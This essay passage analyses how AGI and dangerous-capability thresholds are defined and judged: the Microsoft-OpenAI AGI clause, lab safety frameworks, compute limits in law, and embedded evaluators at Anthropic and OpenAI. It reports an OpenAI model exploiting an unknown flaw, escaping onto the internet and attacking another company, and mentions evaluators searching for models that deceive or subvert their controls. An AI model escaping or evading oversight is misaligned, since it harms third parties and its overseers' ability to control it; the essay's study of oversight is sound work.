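On 27 April 2026 the companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Willison and Foley both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Brockman's answer in September confirmed it.

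The cap is $38 billion, according to GeekWire, which cites The Information. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue.

An example shows why both companies might have preferred this. Suppose OpenAI expects revenue of $50 billion a year for five years and would owe Microsoft $50 billion in total, but there is a 40% chance that a panel verifies AGI halfway through, which would cut the total to $25 billion. On average OpenAI would pay $40 billion (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25), close to the reported cap of $38 billion. Microsoft could then accept a definite $38 billion without giving up much, and both companies would avoid the legal costs of a dispute over whether AGI had been reached.

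OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft through a declaration of AGI, but the payments were now capped and it was free to use other clouds. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's commitment to use $250 billion of Azure services by 2032 remained in place (Fortune, 2026). After April, neither company could gain under this contract from an early or late declaration.

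Musk's case went to trial at about the same time, but the court never had to decide what AGI means. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors the case was about broken promises and barred both sides from going into detail on AGI's risks, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The trial is relevant here mainly because it made the 2019 definition public, a few days or weeks after the companies had stopped using it.

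### Hurricanes and new drugs

Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to investors. The investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster strikes. Early bonds often had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

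A precise trigger can still miss the event that people care about. Suppose a bond pays an insurer $200 million if a gauge at the airport records winds above 200 km/h. If a storm floods the city but the gauge records only 190, the insurer loses $300 million and receives nothing. Insurers call this basis risk. They can accept it because records of past storms let them estimate how often it will happen. If the gauge would have missed one damaging storm in five, they can pay investors less interest or buy extra cover.

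The $100 billion test had the same weakness, since profits could fall short of the threshold even with AGI, or reach it without AGI. There are no past cases of AGI from which to estimate how often either would happen. Two companies can therefore write an AGI trigger that is easy to apply, but they will struggle to work out what it is worth.

Drug companies use a different solution. When one buys another, it may pay $1 billion at once and promise $500 million more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a certain drug by the end of 2029. The two companies don't need to agree on what makes a drug safe or effective, because the regulator will decide that anyway, for the sake of patients, and has no stake in the $500 million. The deadline also keeps the question from staying open forever.

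No regulator certifies AGI, but a contract could use a result that someone else produces for other reasons. For example, OpenAI's payments could have depended on the Remote Labor Index, as scored by human judges. With a single cut-off at 50%, one disputed project out of 240 could decide whether OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion that year. With a sliding scale, where Microsoft's share fell steadily from 20% of revenue to nothing as the score rose from 40% to 60%, one project would change the payment by only about $208 million.

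The parties would also have to prevent each other from influencing the result. A company that buys a drug and owes the seller $500 million on approval has a reason to delay applying for approval. An AI company could keep its best model away from the testers, or train it on projects that closely resemble the test. The contract would therefore have to specify which models count, including unreleased ones, and who can order a test. If billions of dollars depended on the index, the organisation that runs it would also come under pressure it was not set up to handle.

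### What the removal shows

Reuters blames the trouble mainly on vague wording, and there is a good case for that. OpenAI reportedly thought a coding agent might count as AGI, while Nadella was waiting for an economic boom. In 2025 the companies added a panel to judge the question, but a definition that can't rule out either position gives the panel little basis for a decision. If the companies agreed on a usable test, they didn't announce it.

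Better wording would not have solved everything. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have wanted to know how long it would keep paying Microsoft. A precise test would let them check whether AGI had arrived but not predict when it would, and forecasts of that date, such as Metaculus's, keep shifting. The April announcement stresses certainty and predictability, and a fixed end date with a cap provides more of both than any definition of AGI could.

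The companies also had reasons unrelated to AGI for rewriting the agreement in April. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google that were hard to reconcile with Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft was working with Anthropic, and by June it was building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). The companies might have rewritten the agreement even if the AGI clause had been clear.

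The removal is therefore good evidence against tying a large, all-or-nothing payment to an undefined word, but only weak evidence against precise triggers with smaller consequences, which the companies don't seem to have tried. Nobody knows how well the panel would have worked, because OpenAI never sent it a declaration.

A private contract is also a weak commitment to the public because the two companies that signed it can cancel it without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's original promise to license only pre-AGI technology arguably protected the public, but the public had no say when Microsoft obtained rights to post-AGI models. Such a promise would be harder to trade away if an outsider had the right to object. This is realistic, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

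If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to turn Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" into a formal declaration. An independent panel of experts would then have had to decide whether the company had built AGI. By dropping the clause, the two companies avoided an expensive dispute, but the public lost a rare chance to see such a panel apply a definition that both sides had accepted beforehand.

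## Attaching safety duties to the criterion: capability thresholds in lab frameworks and law

While Microsoft and OpenAI were arguing over what would count as AGI, OpenAI and its competitors were writing safety frameworks, policies that name particular abilities and the precautions each one requires. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a framework.

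Basing safety duties on a specific ability avoids much of the trouble with OpenAI's charter, because nobody has to decide first whether a model is generally intelligent. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon needs safeguards even if it fails at ordinary tasks. It is also clearer how to test for a specific ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry group, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps, with or without the model's help. If 10% succeed alone and 35% succeed with the model, the model clearly helps, but someone still has to decide how much help should require safeguards.

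The ability closest to AGI in these frameworks is automating AI research. A system that could do this might help build more capable successors faster than people could check them.

### Three thresholds for automated AI research

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the threshold can be crossed in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, provided it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

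Progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the improvement in a year. If better algorithms and more computing together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, two years of progress give an 81-fold improvement, and Anthropic would need to see roughly that in one year.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its *Preparedness Framework* and kept only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A model rates High for self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It rates Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

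Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One level in Version 3, from September 2025, covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Another covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some fields to catch potential problems earlier.

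| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | All of its research staff, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research scientist | Any team improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Faster progress | Twice as fast | Five times as fast, for several months | "Substantially" faster |
| Evidence | Its own analysis, with no fixed tests | Tests and expert judgement | Early-warning tests, then an overall assessment |
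| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Stronger security and monitoring, with a delay only in some cases | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Stronger protection against theft, and a written safety case before general release |

Suppose a system can do all of a company's AI research at four times the human cost, and the pace of progress triples for six months. The system crosses Anthropic's threshold on cost alone. It misses OpenAI's speed criterion, and it is unclear whether it counts as a "superhuman research scientist". Under Google DeepMind's framework, it is too expensive to count as replacing a team, but it has probably accelerated progress "substantially". The three companies could therefore have different duties even if they agreed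 on all the facts.

The duties are also unevenly specified. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI never defines those safeguards and that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a similar critique of Google DeepMind's update, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and the framework too reliant on internal judgement.

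### When the tests stop ruling anything out

A company that wants to avoid these duties needs evidence of what its model can't do. A score of 40% on a hard test provides some, because the model failed most of the tasks, but a score of 99% provides almost none. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that the lack of such evidence undermines the reasoning companies use to justify releases, and benchmark saturation has caused this problem for Anthropic.

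Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, the company required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. This was a sensible response to imperfect tests, but it made the advance commitment less useful, since Anthropic could now choose the evidence after seeing how the model had done.

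In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them. It could no longer rule this out, which was enough under its policy. Anthropic could adopt the safeguards straight away while it tested further whether the model needed even more safeguards.

Automated research was harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model. None thought that better tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required assessments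 "more subjective than we would like".

The survey is useful evidence, since these people use the model for this work. But they work for the company that wanted to release it, and the group is small. If one in six of the company's researchers had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time.

Anthropic also used trendlines as evidence. With Claude Mythos Preview, it began using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, the model improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic found that the threshold didn't apply because it attributed the faster improvement to human research.

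OpenAI had to make a similar decision about hacking. A model reaches its Critical level for cyber ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, yet OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold works.

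The wording can support either view. One flaw isn't "many", and someone interviewed by Fortune suggested that the model might have to exploit a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the operating system. But a model that breaks out and attacks a company sounds a lot like one that can devise an attack on its own. OpenAI could have prevented some of this dispute by publishing a few worked examples beforehand.

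On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and OpenAI's largest planned run of it was still on hold.

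OpenAI had adopted expensive safeguards in response to a mere possibility. The monitoring alone needed about a fifth as much computing as the activity it covered. The framework had specified in advance the capability that would trigger safeguards, but OpenAI defined many of the security requirements only in the weeks after its earlier model's escape.

### Why "cannot rule out" suits a duty but not a declaration

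The earlier formula for setting a pass mark weighs the loss from acting wrongly against the loss from wrongly failing to act. It explains why companies add safeguards on such weak evidence. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $20 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes $2 billion of damage on average. A company should then add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%.

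If 100 models each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, putting safeguards on all of them would waste $1.8 billion on the 90 or so that are not. Releasing them all without safeguards would cause about $20 billion of damage. But if companies used the same rule to declare AGI for 100 models that each had a 10% chance of being AGI, about 90 of the declarations would be false.

The two uses also create opposite incentives for testing. A company that doesn't test its model can't rule anything out, so a safety duty based on this rule gives it a reason to test. If the same rule were used to declare achievement, the company that tested least would qualify most easily. OpenAI could truthfully say today that it can't rule out that Astra is AGI, because nobody has agreed on what evidence would rule it out.

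The rule becomes less useful if it applies to every new model. As tests saturate, a company can rule out fewer capabilities, so it adds precautions that it suspects are unnecessary. Some precautions also make models less useful to users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less helpful to people building frontier language models, because recent models could speed up their own development. Willison (2026) drew attention to this restriction, which users might not notice, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

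Uncertainty doesn't always lead to more safeguards, either. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It released the closely related Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This is defensible if the judgment is unlikely to be wrong, but "some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 30% chance of error, and a commitment would need to set a limit on that chance.

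### Almost twice as fast

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic "determines" that one of the two conditions holds. This is a much stronger requirement than being unable to rule out that one holds.

In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as on the expected trendline and well below its human engineers. In July, it judged that Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated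 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but a threshold has to be set somewhere. The problem was the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", which would fairly describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, so readers who didn't know the number couldn't tell how close Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

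Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If we treat the interval as a rough guide to probability, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. The threshold would therefore be met if it applies whenever a doubling in the pace of progress can't be ruled out, but not if it applies only when a doubling is probable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

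Even a confirmed doubling would not show how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that about 80% was due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50% once the growth in computing for experiments is counted. In his model, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its computing, progress doubles. But the extra labour alone would make progress only 46% faster, and the extra computing alone 37% faster.

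The credit is hard to divide because the two are connected. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more experiments worth running, which gives the company a reason to buy more computing power. Tadepalli's objection may not matter much under Anthropic's wording, which requires only that it be *plausible* that automation accounts for a *substantial* part, and a 40% share could easily count as substantial.

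In early November Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report and the policy, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since the interval extends well below 2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure, so measurement is unlikely to get easier.

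Anthropic had meanwhile revised the threshold twice. In April it clarified that the threshold meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of each researcher. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It gave reasons for both changes and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reason for the July change is fair, since the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration. But the change made the threshold harder to cross, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. An AI company often knows its test results long before the public does, so it should announce a change to a threshold before it has seen the results, not just before they are published.

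### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic replaced this in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

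Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and no company acting alone could meet the requirements for the most dangerous models. The policy itself stresses competition. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one and pauses for six months. For the last three months of the pause, the careless company has the most capable model, and the careful one has less influence over what happens next.

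Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can show they are safe, and its own precautions are worse. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of being able to show this, there is only a 41% chance that all four can. In a close race with even one careless competitor, Anthropic has no duty to wait, although it says it would strongly consider waiting.

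The new policy reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to either show that a model was far from a threshold or add safeguards. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, whose models and safeguards it can't inspect.

OpenAI had taken a similar step. Its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports. Yet in August 2026 it slowed its own training without waiting for anyone else. This weakens the argument that no company can slow down alone, although a slowdown of a few weeks is much easier to sustain than a pause of unknown length.

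Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety went further, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

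*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, argues in defence of these policies that one of their aims was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A promise can serve that aim if breaking it would be embarrassing, even if the company remains able to break it. Companies probably did work harder on safeguards because of their published policies, so Anthropic's old policy may have done some good even though the company later abandoned part of it.

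The critics' strongest point is the timing. Anthropic wrote on 10 February that it was finding one of its research thresholds increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later, it dropped its promise to pause. By November it thought it might be about to cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration, so it had removed the promise less than a year before it might have had to keep it. But Anthropic made the change openly, explained it, and did so before any competitor had forced it to, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy.

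Anthropic's reasons support a law more than no pause at all. If the problem is that careless competitors would overtake a company that stops, a rule that binds everyone would solve it, at least within one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps building better AI (Amodei, 2026).

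### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as its main threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold only determines who has the burden of proof.

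California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish frameworks when it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law specifies the capability thresholds, so a company could set a very high one and still comply, as long as it published and followed its framework.

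Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. But companies can choose which promises go into the legal document. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company can therefore withdraw a voluntary promise, such as a promise to pause, without changing the document that the state enforces.

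Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would attach the heaviest consequence, a ban, to superintelligent AI and also to systems with listed "precursor" traits, so regulators would not have to wait for agreement on superintelligence itself. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists.

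A list of traits is easier to apply than a general definition, which is also why the company frameworks name particular abilities. But a ban needs a higher standard of proof than a duty to add monitoring, because imposing one by mistake does much more harm. If wrongly banning a system were as harmful as wrongly allowing it, the formula would require a probability above 50%, compared with 1% in the safeguards example. A trait that is useful as an early warning could therefore be too weak to justify a ban. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

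### Can computing power stand in for ability?

Lawmakers have good reasons to like compute thresholds. A company can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. An operation count also doesn't saturate or leak into training data, as a benchmark can. A compute threshold's usefulness depends on how well the count tracks what a model can do.

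Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world assumed models would improve mainly through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. That reasoning happens after training, so it doesn't count towards a limit on training operations.

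On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than additional computing had. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world and still fall below the limit in SB 53.

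The law could still cover Anthropic, because one larger model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10²⁶. The worry raised there was that other developers might soon be able to train a dangerous model without a large computing cluster, while some proposed international agreements would monitor only such clusters.

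*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the EU's 10²⁵ limit after about 15 months. Lawmakers could lower the limits every year, but the lower limits would also cover many harmless models. Compute is a better basis for deciding which companies have to test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous, so the EU's right to designate smaller models is a sensible backup.

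OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. People often express loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

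Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so it avoids the main weakness of an operation count. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, because otherwise a limit of 8 could be strict for one company and lenient for another.

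Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking measures more closely tied to the danger, including how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee those systems' actions. These measures are harder to standardise than an operation count, but an efficient new algorithm wouldn't make them obsolete.

A law has to cover models before their release, whichever measure it uses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A company can use such a model to speed up its research for months before any customer sees it.

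## Choosing who decides

A company's employees know its unreleased model best, and they have the most to gain or lose from a verdict on it. Outsiders are more impartial, but they usually see only what the company shows them. Whoever writes a commitment has to accept one of these weaknesses or divide the judging between insiders and outsiders.

### Nine candidates

An adjudicator should be independent of everyone who profits from the verdict, and should have access to the system, the competence to test it and the power to publish the result. The table compares nine candidates on these points and gives a real example of each.

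| Candidate | Real case | Independence | Access | Competence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | OpenAI's, under the 2019 contract | Very low | Full | High, with staff to advise it | Full, but it can stay silent |
| Panel agreed by contract | Microsoft and OpenAI's, from October 2025 | Depends on who picks it | Depends on the contract | Can be high | Depends on the contract |
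| Judges chosen by two bettors | Marcus and Brundage's | High | Public products | Varies by task | Full |
| Forecasting platform | Metaculus, on the Loebner Prize | High | Public information | Good at reading rules, does no testing | Full |
| Benchmark's authors | ARC Prize Foundation, on Astra | Fairly high | The model, from outside | High on one kind of test | Full |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic | Partial | Close to an employee's | High on AI, lower on other work | Subject to redactions |
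| Government institute | US and UK institutes, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 | High from companies, low from politicians | By agreement with the company | High on security risks | Subject to secrecy |
| Learned society | AGI Society, on the claims of September 2026 | Mixed, since members build AI too | Public information | Broad | Full |
| Court | Musk v. Altman | High | Can order disclosure | Relies on expert witnesses | Full, though it may seal evidence |

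A forecasting platform can leave a question undecided without anyone losing money, as Metaculus did when it closed its Loebner Prize question as ambiguous. Under a contract, the same answer could leave it unclear who is owed billions of dollars.

Courts can't easily avoid giving an answer, and they are used to ruling on disputed words. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because an import tax applied only to vegetables. The judges accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit but ruled that it was a vegetable for tax purposes, since people ordinarily use the word that way. A court could similarly rule on what "AGI" means in one contract without settling the question for scientists. That ruling would be harder to make, because "AGI" has no ordinary usage comparable to the shared understanding of how people ate tomatoes in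 1893.

A learned society can define a word for a whole field if the field already accepts its authority, but no society has that standing in AI. The International Astronomical Union had it in astronomy in 2006, when a few hundred of its roughly 9,000 members voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some astronomers still object, but most textbooks follow the vote.

Government institutes are independent of the companies, but their governments can redirect them. The American institute that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet has since changed its name, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the institute was about to get a new director.

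### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei of Anthropic promised that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". By 13 October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. This worry is reasonable, but the same information can also show how risky a model is, so a company that removes it to protect a secret may remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding.

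Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the terms. Six METR employees get company computers, a place to work and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk team. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the internal design of the models. The rest of METR's staff are kept separate from the team's work.

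Anthropic can't stop the team from publishing. It can demand the removal of information in categories fixed beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR may tell the public how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, because Anthropic decides what they see and they need its approval to publish.

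Two METR reports came out that autumn under different terms. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but had cut nothing. Their review was critical. They agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, according to 春夏冬. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

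The second was the November assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. This time Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

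A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

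The last objection is the most serious. METR's October review shows that its staff will criticise Anthropic, but they haven't yet had to give a verdict that would cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily and no law yet requires it to keep them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners when it dislikes their findings.

### OpenAI's four agreements

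Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also observed. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask the assessors to delay publication.

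Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them during training, testing or internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask them to remove even the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may disclose the refusal.

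METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role sounds like contract work, which seems right. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

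The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level" and that it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

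| Evaluator and company | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, review of 20 October | The whole review or any part | That Anthropic had this power and removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, assessment of 5 November | Anything not already public | Whether the findings relied on removed evidence |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced on 15 October | Information in fixed categories | How much access it had and whether a removal was justified |
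| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff | How removals and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused and how the limits affected its conclusions |

### What evaluators would need to rule on AGI

None of these agreements requires anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. The evaluators study risk, and METR stressed some years ago in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it hadn't meant to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. To rule on an AGI claim, the evaluators would need a criterion that someone else had written before the evaluators got to know the model.

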